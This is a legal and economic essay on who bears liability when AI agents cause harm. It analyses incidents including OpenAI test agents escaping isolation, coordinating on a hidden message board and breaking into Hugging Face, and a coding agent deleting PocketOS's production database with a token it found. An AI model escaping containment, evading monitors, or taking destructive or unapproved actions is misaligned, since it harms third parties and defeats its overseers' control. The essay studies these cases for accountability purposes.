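In *Acting with AI*, Yiheng Yao of Stanford doubts that any single comparison can cover everything agents do. Yao would choose the rule based on how the person and the agent were working together at the step that caused the harm.

| Type of interaction | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The person controls each step | Ordinary product liability and warnings |
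| Joint planning, person in charge | The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | The control test for independent contractors |
| Joint planning, agent advising | The agent recommends and the person acts | Professional negligence and negligent misrepresentation |
| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it | Strict product liability for the developer |

Yao's example of an agent choosing the means is the one Sebastian Heyneman asked to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to buy a sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had asked for access but had not approved the method. Yao compares him to someone hiring a contractor, and would look first to the companies that let the agent make such a commitment without asking him. *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed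 a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, illustrates the advisory type. The lawyers should have checked the citations, but the developer would bear more of the blame if its product had presented them as verified.

The idea of autonomous drift is based on an old distinction in employment law. A delivery driver who stops for lunch on his route has made a detour, and his employer remains liable for his driving. If he sets off to visit a friend in another city, he is on a "frolic" of his own and his employer is not liable. Yao treats an agent that abandons its task as on a frolic, and so would not hold the user liable.

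Yao would have courts classify a harmful step by answering four questions from the agent's logs. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of stated subgoals or commands connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, for instance by affecting other people, without asking for confirmation?

The property manager had given the boiler agent a goal, and switching off the alarm served that goal because each restart burned gas, so this was joint planning rather than drift. The agent also endangered tenants without asking anybody, so Yao would look to whoever had given it unrestricted access to the alarm. That could be the vendor, if the product came with full access, or the property manager, if it granted the access during setup. The manager's share of the responsibility would grow if the vendor had offered approvals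 with a clear warning and the manager had knowingly switched them off.

This sensible result ties liability to the settings that determined who controlled the risk. Yao would also require developers to build agents that ask before high-risk actions, show how certain they are, check that they are still on task and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the scheme against decided cases.

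The rule for drift is harder to defend. A victim can still sue a human employee who goes on a frolic, but when an agent does the same, the victim can sue only the companies. Yao therefore moves the whole loss to the developer under strict liability for a defective design. But a victim who cannot point to a better design may lose that claim and get nothing. The rule also frees the user from liability when an agent has strayed furthest, which weakens the user's reason to check on it.

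It would also give every defendant a reason to argue about what the agent was trying to do. The property manager would say that the boiler agent had drifted, and the vendor would say that it had merely chosen a bad way to save gas. Both would search the logs for subgoals the agent had stated, which can be unreliable evidence.

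## Two incidents of 2026 tested against both comparisons

The boiler case is invented, and its facts are tidy. In two real incidents of 2026, the roles were divided in opposite ways. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had built the agents, set their task and run them, and the victim was another business. In April, a coding agent deleted the database of a small software company called PocketOS. The developer, the integrator and the cloud provider were three separate companies, and PocketOS, the deployer, was itself the victim.

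No court has ruled on either incident. What follows about liability is therefore analysis, based on the general American rules described earlier.

### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. In its disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it ran the test with reduced safeguards to find out the most the models could do. The agents worked in an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet.

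OpenAI had several warnings that the isolation was failing. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report. A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents overloaded a piece of internal software, and investigators found that somebody or something had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the software offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

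The agents were back on the internet the next day. From 11 to 13 July they were inside Hugging Face's production systems, mostly looking for clues about how the test would score them. They ran commands on 41 of its data-processing workers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports that the campaign lasted about four and a half days, including two and a half inside Hugging Face.

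Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI could have ended the test at any point, but its own alarm did not go off until 19 July, and that alarm concerned activity inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

The intrusion did less damage than its scale suggests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal data and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and data. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The agents also used a few accounts belonging to customers of other services. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic later reviewed its own records and found three unrelated cases of its AI doing the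 same thing.

### Was OpenAI careless?

OpenAI fits the operator comparison better than the property manager does. It chose the task, decided what the agents could access, could stop them, and wanted the results. Nobody steered the agents step by step, but only OpenAI had any say in what they did. The closest self-driving car case is Nilsson's claim against General Motors, which had built the test car and put it on the street.

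A duty of care is therefore easy to establish. A company that trains agents to break into computers and then runs them creates an obvious risk to anyone whose computers they can reach. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed". That may well be true, but it doesn't answer a negligence claim, because the claim would concern how OpenAI ran the test.

Hugging Face's best evidence of a breach of duty is OpenAI's decision to resume the test on 7 July. By then OpenAI knew that agents in the test had taken over part of its own infrastructure. Suppose that pausing the test for another month to rebuild the isolation would have cost $1 million, and that an intrusion into another company would cause $10 million of harm. The delay would have been worth its cost if it cut the chance of an intrusion by more than 10 percentage points. Given what happened in May and June, a jury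 could reasonably find that it would have.

Causation is also easiest to show for that decision. Wijk and colleagues date the incident to test runs launched from 7 July onwards, so without the restart there would have been no intrusion that week. It is harder to show that stopping the earlier run on 27 June would have prevented the intrusion, since OpenAI might have started another run before July.

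OpenAI would reply that it responded to the warnings by blocking the weaknesses it had found, and that the agents got out through a different one nobody had known about. This is a fair point about that weakness, but under the reasoning in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it comes about. Agents had already escaped by exploiting the same software, and in May, during unrelated work, some had used Hugging Face credentials they found online.

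OpenAI could add that the people leading the response in July did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May. A court would probably reject this argument, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work.

OpenAI could have taken other precautions. It states that the guardrails in its commercial products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It had left its usual safeguards off so that they would not distort the results. That is a good reason to remove a safeguard that makes a model refuse to hack, but a monitor that only alerts staff would not have affected the results.

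The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A test of maximum ability needs some very hard tasks, so an expert witness might not object to including them. The expert could still say that a careful tester would have given the agents an acceptable way to stop.

In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. The warnings before 7 July would make that inference easier here than in most cases.

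### What Hugging Face lost

The claim is weakest on damage. Hugging Face spent money on specialists, staff time and new credentials, and the economic loss rule may bar negligence claims for purely financial losses like these. Copying a file also leaves the original in place. Hugging Face's best argument is that the agents damaged property, namely the machines it had to rebuild.

Hugging Face could also allege trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone else's belongings. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected such a claim over a former employee's mass emails because they had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked, and the time Intel's staff spent on the emails was not enough. Hugging Face has a better case, since the agents ran their own commands on its machines. But trespass, like American hacking statutes, requires an intentional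 act, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to access Hugging Face's machines.

Hugging Face could also try to sue for breach of contract if its customer terms prohibited unauthorised access, since OpenAI was a customer at the time.

OpenAI's main defence would be that Hugging Face was partly at fault. The agents used flaws in Hugging Face's software and credentials that its users had left in public. A jury might reduce the award for that, but it might also hesitate to blame a company for failing to withstand hundreds of agents that a leading laboratory had trained to persist.

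OpenAI could also argue that testing dangerous abilities before release protects everybody, and that liability would discourage such testing. The benefit is real, but Hugging Face could accept both points and still say that OpenAI should have contained the test properly. Liability is more likely to discourage candour than to discourage testing. Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own publications and from the investigators it invited in. Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware, while drafting their report, that it might deter other companies from inviting outsiders.

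Hugging Face has not announced a lawsuit or a settlement. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but a negligence claim would not require malicious intent. Delangue asked for full records of what the agents had done, TechSpot reported, and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). Public authorities may go further, since more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents, according to Axios.

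### A prototype that OpenAI never sold

A product claim would probably fail at the first step, because OpenAI was not a commercial seller of the model behind most of the attack. That model was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and the company never intended to release. OpenAI had not sold, leased or given it to anyone.

The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the outside investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it. Hugging Face could argue that this part of the attack came from a commercial product. But OpenAI was running these copies itself, without some of the safeguards in the version it sold. A carmaker that removes the brakes from one of its own cars for an experiment and loses control of it has used a car carelessly, which is different from selling a car without brakes.

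Even if a court overlooked the lack of a sale, it would have trouble identifying a defect. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and had deliberately switched off safeguards, and both choices made sense for a model that was never meant to leave the laboratory. They became dangerous because OpenAI failed to contain the agents, which was a failure in how it ran the test.

Hugging Face might instead bring a claim against JFrog, which developed Artifactory, the package-management program through which the agents escaped. OpenAI hosted its own copy. Artifactory was a commercial product with real flaws, so there is at least a seller to sue. JFrog could answer that it sold a tool for storing and distributing software packages, and that OpenAI chose to make it part of the barrier around agents trained in hacking.

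The EU's new directive would not fill the gap, because it excludes both products this old and claims by businesses.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider.

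The agent ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a deletion command. Within nine seconds, the command erased the live database and the backups that Railway stored on the same volume. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old.

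The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He had noticed the deletion quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion was already complete.

Railway later recovered the data from disaster backups it keeps elsewhere. By 27 April Crane was thanking the company and offering to help improve its tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The lasting loss was therefore a few days of disruption and a lot of emergency work, much less than it first appeared.

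### Four companies and one deletion

As the deployer, PocketOS chose the task, wrote rules for the agent and benefited from the work. It would therefore look like the operator in a claim by anyone else, and in its own claim the same facts are evidence that it was partly to blame.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and stored it where the agent could read it. He says Railway never warned him that the token could also delete data. PocketOS also lacked a recent backup outside the volume, although Railway's documentation, as Crane quotes it, stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway advises customers with live systems to set up backups and rehearse restoring them. A rehearsal might have revealed the problem before the incident.

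Railway's role in the accident is unusual because it ran the service that carried out the command but supplied neither the agent nor the model. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, concedes that customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a command sent directly by software took effect at once. It also concedes that the token had access to the whole account, and that Railway offered narrower tokens but had not made it obvious which one to choose.

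Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands from software. Under the federal rules of evidence, PocketOS could not use that change to prove negligence or a defect. It wouldn't need to, because the dashboard already had the delay before the accident, which shows the safeguard was practical. Railway could respond that other customers' automated systems relied on commands taking effect immediately, and that it could not tell an agent with a valid token from a person with one.

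It is less clear that a better choice of token would have saved the database. As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens mainly restricted access by project or environment. A token restricted to staging would have protected the live data. But PocketOS needed to manage the web addresses of its live service, and a token for that environment might still have been able to delete the volume. Railway's answer therefore does not resolve Crane's complaint that he could not restrict a token to one kind of operation.

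PocketOS could allege a design defect against Anysphere because Cursor let the agent use a credential it had found by chance to delete something permanently without asking anybody. Crane quotes Anysphere's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands that would "alter or destroy production environments". He also cites earlier cases in which users said that Cursor had ignored instructions, which would help show that Anysphere should have expected this incident.

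The alternative design is harder to specify for a coding agent than the lock on the boiler alarm. A heating vendor knows which command switches off the alarm, but Anysphere could not list every dangerous command, because its agent can connect to thousands of services, each with its own commands. It might instead have required approval whenever an agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. That would interrupt some legitimate work, and a jury would have to decide whether the added safety justified the interruptions.

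Under the component rule, PocketOS would probably have to show that Anthropic's model was itself defective. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced what he calls a confession, a statement that it had guessed and had broken its rules. Like any model's account of its own reasons, this is not very reliable. The main rule it quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, but the agent had sent its command to a cloud provider.

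Anthropic could argue from this that nobody had clearly prohibited the deletion. A careful programmer would still have taken the hint, and PocketOS could say that a model sold for coding should do the same. To prove a defect, PocketOS would need evidence of how often this model and its rivals make such mistakes, because one deletion doesn't show that the model was worse than it should have been.

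Each company's conduct was probably a cause of the loss. The database would have survived if the agent had asked first, if the token had been out of its reach, or if Railway had delayed the deletion. A jury could divide the responsibility among the companies.

### What the contracts leave

Unlike the boiler tenant, PocketOS had agreed to terms of service, so the contracts might matter more than anyone's fault. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for Cursor took effect on 13 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. Under these terms, customers bear all the risks of using the agent's suggestions, and also the risk of data loss if they let Cursor run code without review. Anysphere supplies the software "as is", excludes liability for lost profits and other indirect losses, and caps its other liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Some companies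 negotiate a separate agreement, which would replace these terms.

PocketOS could contest some of these terms. The clause on unreviewed code applies only to customers who enabled that feature, and it is unclear from Crane's account whether PocketOS had. Courts also commonly refuse to enforce such limits in cases of gross negligence or fraud. But the cap expressly covers both negligence and contract claims, and courts usually enforce caps between businesses.

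Railway's *Terms of Service* also make customers responsible for the security of their credentials, cap damages, and send disputes to arbitration. A private arbitrator might therefore decide the claim against Railway, and other victims would learn little from the result.

To see what the terms do to the claim, suppose that the disruption cost PocketOS $50,000 and that it paid Anysphere $200 a month. A jury might divide the responsibility like this:

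| Company | Share of responsibility | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 40% | $20,000 |
| Railway | 30% | $15,000 |
| Anysphere | 20% | $10,000 |
| Anthropic | 10% | $5,000 |

PocketOS would bear its own $20,000. Anysphere's cap would reduce its payment from $10,000 to $1,200, and Railway's might reduce its payment too. The economic loss rule might bar PocketOS from recovering the $5,000 from Anthropic. PocketOS could argue that the deleted records were its property, but since Railway restored them, the argument would be worth little. The amount left to recover would be too small to justify the legal fees.

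The rental companies never accepted Anysphere's terms, so the cap does not bind them, but their losses were also financial. Their most direct claim would be against PocketOS under their contracts with it. PocketOS could not easily defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone, just as Air Canada could not disclaim responsibility for its chatbot. A company in PocketOS's position may therefore have to compensate its customers in full and recover almost nothing from its suppliers.

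Crane wrote soon after the deletion that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. Neither he nor the rental companies have announced a claim, and recovering the data removed most of the reason for one.

### The four claims side by side

The table shows how each claim would probably fare in an American court. For PocketOS, it covers the claims against Anysphere and Railway, which are stronger than the one against Anthropic.

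| | Hugging Face, negligence | Hugging Face, product liability | PocketOS, negligence | PocketOS, product liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty or sale | OpenAI created the risk and owed a duty of care | No sale of the agents | Both suppliers owed some care, subject to their contracts | Anysphere sold Cursor, though a court might call it a service; Railway's hosting is a service |
| Breach or defect | Strong, because of the warnings before 7 July | Hard to separate from careless testing | Arguable against both | Arguable against Anysphere |
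| Causation | Strong | Strong, if there was a defect | Shared with PocketOS | Shared with PocketOS |
| Recoverable damage | Doubtful, mostly the cost of responding | Doubtful for the same reason | Doubtful, mostly lost time and revenue | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Main defence | Hugging Face's own security flaws | The agents were not a product on the market | Liability caps and PocketOS's own carelessness | Liability caps and PocketOS's own carelessness |
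| Probable result | The best of the four, but it could fail on damage | Fails | Little or no money | Little or no money |

The kind of loss limits all four claims, whichever comparison a court prefers. An injury would change the results. If the deleted database had held a clinic's medication records, and a patient had received the wrong drug because they were missing, the economic loss rule would not apply to her injury, and she would not have signed anyone's terms. She could accuse the clinic of careless use and Anysphere of selling a defective agent, and it would matter a great deal which she could prove.

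If agents escaping from a laboratory's test had caused the same injury, she would probably have only a negligence claim.

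## Which company can prevent the harm most cheaply

PocketOS, Anysphere and Railway could each have saved the PocketOS database. An economist would compare what that would have cost each company and put the liability on the one that could have done it most cheaply, called the least-cost avoider.

If the law instead makes a company pay for accidents that only somebody else can prevent cheaply, the company will either accept the accidents or buy an expensive precaution, and nobody will take the cheap one. Herbosch thinks the least-cost avoider is generally the developer, which chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards, and can spread their cost through its prices. He uses "developer" for everyone who supplies the agent, so in the boiler case the word covers both the vendor and the laboratory.

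### The lock and the approvals together

The earlier examples judged the property manager's approvals and the vendor's lock mostly one at a time. When both are available, the total cost to everyone, including the tenants, depends on which precautions the companies take:

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total per building per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
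| Approvals only | $2,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Lock only | $300 | $500 | $800 |
| Both | $2,300 | $400 | $2,700 |

The last row assumes that an approver would also miss the causes of most accidents that get past the lock. If the two precautions worked independently, as assumed earlier for the lock, the expected loss with both would be $100 and the total would be $2,400. The lock alone would still be by far the cheapest choice.

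Once the vendor has installed the lock, approvals cost $2,000 and prevent only $100 of expected loss. Even perfect approvals could prevent no more than $500. So a manager that skips approvals is careless only if the agent has no lock. A vendor that omits the lock is careless whether or not the manager uses approvals, because even with approvals in place, the lock costs $300 and prevents $600 of expected loss.

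A court therefore needs to know what the vendor built before it can judge how the manager ran the agent. Requiring approvals in every building would waste $1,900 a year in each one that had a lock. But if the court excused the vendor because approvals would have prevented the accident, it would encourage the companies to use the $3,000 arrangement when an $800 one was available.

In theory, the companies might reach the $800 arrangement even if the law made the wrong one liable. Suppose the manager were liable for every accident and the vendor for none. The manager's own best precaution would leave it with a cost of $3,000. With a lock, it would face only $500 of expected liability, so it would pay up to $2,500 for the lock, which costs the vendor $300. This is an example of the Coase theorem, which holds that well-informed parties who can bargain freely will find the cheapest arrangement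 whichever of them is liable. Herbosch doubts that it works well for AI, because experiments have not adequately confirmed the theorem and an agent's unpredictability makes it hard for a buyer to know what to bargain for. For example, a manager that has never imagined an agent switching off an alarm will not ask for a lock to prevent it.

### A hazard that only the property manager knows about

Suppose one building in a hundred has an old boiler with a water valve that sticks when anyone closes it too far. The lock does not help, because the agent can cause an accident without touching the alarm. The valve adds a 0.1% annual chance of a $5 million accident, or $5,000 of expected loss a year.

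The manager's engineer knows about the valve and could, for $100 a year, stop the agent from changing it. The vendor could find it only by inspecting every building. If annual inspections cost $1,500 per building, the vendor would spend $150,000 a year to prevent $5,000 of expected loss. The manager is now the least-cost avoider, and would be careless to give the agent control of the valve.

The vendor can still help by asking during setup which controls the agent should never touch. Asking might cost $5 per building, or $500 for each dangerous valve it uncovered. A manager who ignored the question would have little excuse.

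### Herbosch's division of responsibility

Herbosch distinguishes victims who chose to rely on an agent from those who did not. A company that buys an agent can protect itself by relying on it less, so its carelessness should reduce what it recovers from the developer. The tenant did not choose to rely on the agent, so Herbosch would let her sue both the developer and the deployer.

He favours strict liability for developers, especially when a system is too complex for its buyers to understand. For deployers, a court would instead consider whether they relied on the agent reasonably, given its complexity and what the developer had told them. A better-informed deployer would owe more care, and if it fully understood a simple agent, the result could come close to strict liability.

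In the valve example, the manager had all the information it needed and would bear most of the responsibility. If the vendor had not disclosed that the agent could change the alarm, the vendor would bear most of it. The rule also gives developers a reason to explain their agents clearly, because a better-informed customer takes on more of the liability. Vendors may overwhelm customers with warnings, however. To prevent that, courts would have to judge the warnings by what a property manager could realistically understand and act on, rather than by how many pages the vendor sent.

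Under Herbosch's framework, a developer could not escape liability merely by showing that its agent was safer than a person. He would compare the agent with what AI could reasonably achieve, because otherwise developers would have no reason to keep improving their agents. A doctor could likewise be negligent for using an outdated system, even one that outperformed human doctors, if a better one was readily available.

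He suggests handling uncertain causation with the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice. Suppose approvals would have stopped 45% of accidents like the tenant's. They would have prevented $2,250 of expected loss at a cost of $2,000, so the manager was careless to omit them. But they probably would not have prevented this accident, so the tenant would recover nothing from the manager under the ordinary standard of proof. Under the loss-of-chance rule, she would recover 45% of her $5 million loss, or $2.25 million.

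### Taking more care or doing less

A company can reduce accidents by taking more care or by doing less of the risky activity. In driving, for example, the care level is how cautiously somebody drives each mile, and the activity level is how many miles they drive (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*).

Negligence law is good at encouraging care but often leaves people free to choose how much of an activity to do, as the comparison with keeper liability showed. For example, suppose the agent would save only $600 of gas a year in a well-insulated building, where the lock costs $300 and still leaves $500 of expected injuries. Under negligence, the manager and the vendor would use the agent with the lock and gain $300 between them. Under strict liability, they would also pay for the injuries, bringing their cost to $800, so they wouldn't use the agent in that building.

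This is the usual economic argument for strict liability. An English judge made a similar moral argument in 1880, writing that if the profits from a dangerous machine could not pay for the damage it did, the machine harmed the public and people should not use it.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most current agents. His central objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause while receiving only part of the benefit.

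This can reverse the result for the well-insulated building. Burning less gas also reduces air pollution. If cleaner air is worth $400 a year to the neighbours, the agent produces $1,000 of benefits for a total cost of $800, and society is better off using it. But nobody pays the companies for the cleaner air, so under strict liability they would compare their $600 saving with the $800 cost and give up a useful agent, while under negligence they would keep it.

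Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for a general-purpose model, because strict liability would affect countless decisions about what the model should do. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it may train the model to refuse far too often. If it is liable only when giving the answer was unjustified, its interest is closer to the public's.

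Some supporters of strict liability, including Gabriel Weil, would make up for this by subsidising the public benefits of AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse each risky question. To change that, a subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and he doubts that a legislature will create one or that anybody could administer it easily. His reply is convincing for a model that answers millions of different questions, but a subsidy for a heating agent would be easier to design because a government could pay for each unit of gas saved.

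Weil also disputes how much benefit developers fail to capture. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he argues that developers and their customers get most of the benefit of more capable AI, while most of the risk falls on people who have no choice about it. His argument fits the boiler case well, since the manager gets the lower gas bills while the tenant suffers the burns. It fits less well when a model helps with medical research that benefits future patients.

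### Can it be careless to release a model at all?

Weil's argument about activity levels concerns the training and release of frontier models. In a passage quoted by Ramakrishnan, he writes that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" when harm comes from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. His reason is that a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be careless. Courts have already applied this reasoning to other activities. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone*, an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, one judge wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan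 doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer whose defence was that it could not have made its dangerous model safer.

A company can be found negligent for releasing a model that is too dangerous, but negligence law is less useful when each use is reasonable on its own and the company does too much of it. Suppose a vendor installs locked agents in 10,000 buildings, and the remaining risk adds up to $5 million in expected injuries a year. A jury hearing one tenant's case is unlikely to find the vendor negligent for installing agents in too many buildings.

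### Proving that somebody was careless

An agent can also do harm when nobody was obviously careless. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, recalls that Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. OpenAI had built in a safeguard meant to make the agent ask before buying anything. A customer would have to show what was wrong with that safeguard, and doing so would cost far more than $31.43.

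Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule for negligence, like the one in product liability. If a model behaved in a clearly unacceptable way, such as doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, the jury could infer from that behavior alone that the developer had been careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care. The tenant could use this rule against the laboratory if the model had information about what the alarm was for. Unlike under strict liability, the developer could still win by showing that it had tested and trained the model properly.

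He also thinks plaintiffs can manage the difficulty of proving causation, because courts often relax that requirement once there is good evidence of carelessness. The missing approvals are a good fit for the rule in *Zuchowicz v. United States*, where a federal appeals court held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it.

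He also proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care that an agent does not do things that would be intentional wrongs or crimes if a person did them. This would help victims whose losses are only financial or emotional. If courts applied the duty to a laboratory's internal tests, Hugging Face could overcome the economic loss rule, the weakest point in its claim against OpenAI.

To identify the least-cost avoider, a court needs to know what each precaution would have cost and how well it would have worked. The hardest evidence to get is often inside the company. For example, the vendor may be the only one who knows that a lock costs $300. The EU's new disclosure rules will help. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence claims can also reveal such information, because plaintiffs have to investigate how a company made its decisions. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a teenager who died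 by suicide alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

But the threat of lawsuits can also discourage companies from investigating risks. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability wouldn't solve this, because evidence that a company knew of a danger could still increase punitive damages. Although he defends the negligence standard, he concludes that lawsuits are not enough and that the law should empower government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' safety work before anyone gets hurt. His conclusion applies equally to strict liability.

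### When several companies could have helped

The least-cost avoider is easy to identify when one precaution is much better than the others, but often several companies each control a different risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that if the law leaves any of them without liability, that company will invest too little in safety. In its example, a faulty memory system misleads an agent, and the employee who approved the agent's final step is blamed instead of the system's designer.

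Dividing strict liability among the companies can weaken their incentives too. Suppose a flaw in the model creates $1,000 of expected loss per building that no lock can prevent, and the laboratory could remove it for $300. If the law made the laboratory pay a fixed 20% of every loss, fixing the flaw would save it only $200, so it would leave the flaw in place. Under negligence, if the vendor and the manager had been careful, a laboratory that left the flaw in place would be the only careless company and would face the whole $1,000, so it would fix the flaw.

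A laboratory may also invest too little because it cannot charge for all the good that a safer model does. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) mathematically models one AI provider serving several competing businesses. A safer AI system reduces all of their accident costs, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. Making the provider liable leads to similar results because the provider can pass the cost on to its customers. The analysis covers everyday errors rather than catastrophes, and it counts only costs that fall on the businesses, such as lost reputation and regulatory penalties. Customers also can't negotiate on behalf of strangers like the tenant unless the law makes them pay for her injuries.

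### Models that nobody supervises

An open-weight model is one whose numerical values the developer has published, so anyone can download, modify and run it. The developer then cannot monitor the model, correct it or cut off a dangerous user.

If the property manager downloaded such a model and built its own heating agent, it would be the integrator as well as the deployer. It would choose the tools and could add the lock, so it would usually be the least-cost avoider. The developer could take precautions only before release, by testing the model, training it to leave safety devices alone, or deciding not to publish it.

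The harder cases involve users who can't be found or have no money. Weil and colleagues note that the prospect of damages is unlikely to deter terrorists, so liability could influence only the developer. But releasing a model for download makes it harder to sue the developer. A company that hosts its model can keep logs showing who used it for a cyberattack, while the victim of an attack that used a downloaded model may never learn which model was used.

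Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability could encourage developers to release models openly, which is the riskier form of release. If a developer has to pay whenever a victim can trace an attack to its model, it gains by making attacks harder to trace. Negligence creates the same incentive, but the developer also has to consider that a jury may find open release careless. Negligence also lets a court consider the benefits of publishing a model, such as independent safety research and less concentrated market power. This is one of his better arguments, although a jury can only consider the decision to publish if the victim has traced the attack.

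### Companies that cannot pay

A judgment-proof company has too little reason to prevent losses larger than it can pay. Suppose the heating vendor is a startup with $200,000 and only a few customers. A 0.1% chance of a $5 million accident creates an expected loss of $5,000 a year per building, but the startup can lose only the $200,000 it has, so its own expected loss is $200. The lock would reduce that to $20. The startup would have to spend $300 to save $180, so it would leave out the lock, even though the lock would prevent $4,500 of expected injuries.

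Very large companies have the same problem with very large disasters. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose between three safety programmes:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected total under strict liability | Society's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
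| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability the developer would choose the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is much better for everyone else. Negligence does somewhat better, because a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the disaster. If courts required the advanced programme, the developer would spend $50 million on it to avoid an expected total cost of $60 million. But if they required the comprehensive one, the developer would save money by keeping the basic one. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt even the comprehensive programme. On his figures, a company that cared only about money would not have that incentive, because no liability rule can take more than the $5 billion it has.

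The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill, argues that frontier developers should be strictly liable for catastrophic harm because the losses would be too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. A developer might not be able to absorb them either, so strict liability would need support from safety rules or from penalties for smaller accidents, as Weil has proposed.

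### What insurance can add

Compulsory insurance would solve much of the startup's problem. Suppose an insurer charges 10% more than the expected loss. Covering the vendor would cost $5,500 per building per year without the lock and $550 with it. The vendor would save $4,950 in premiums by spending $300 on the lock, and the insurer would pay injured tenants.

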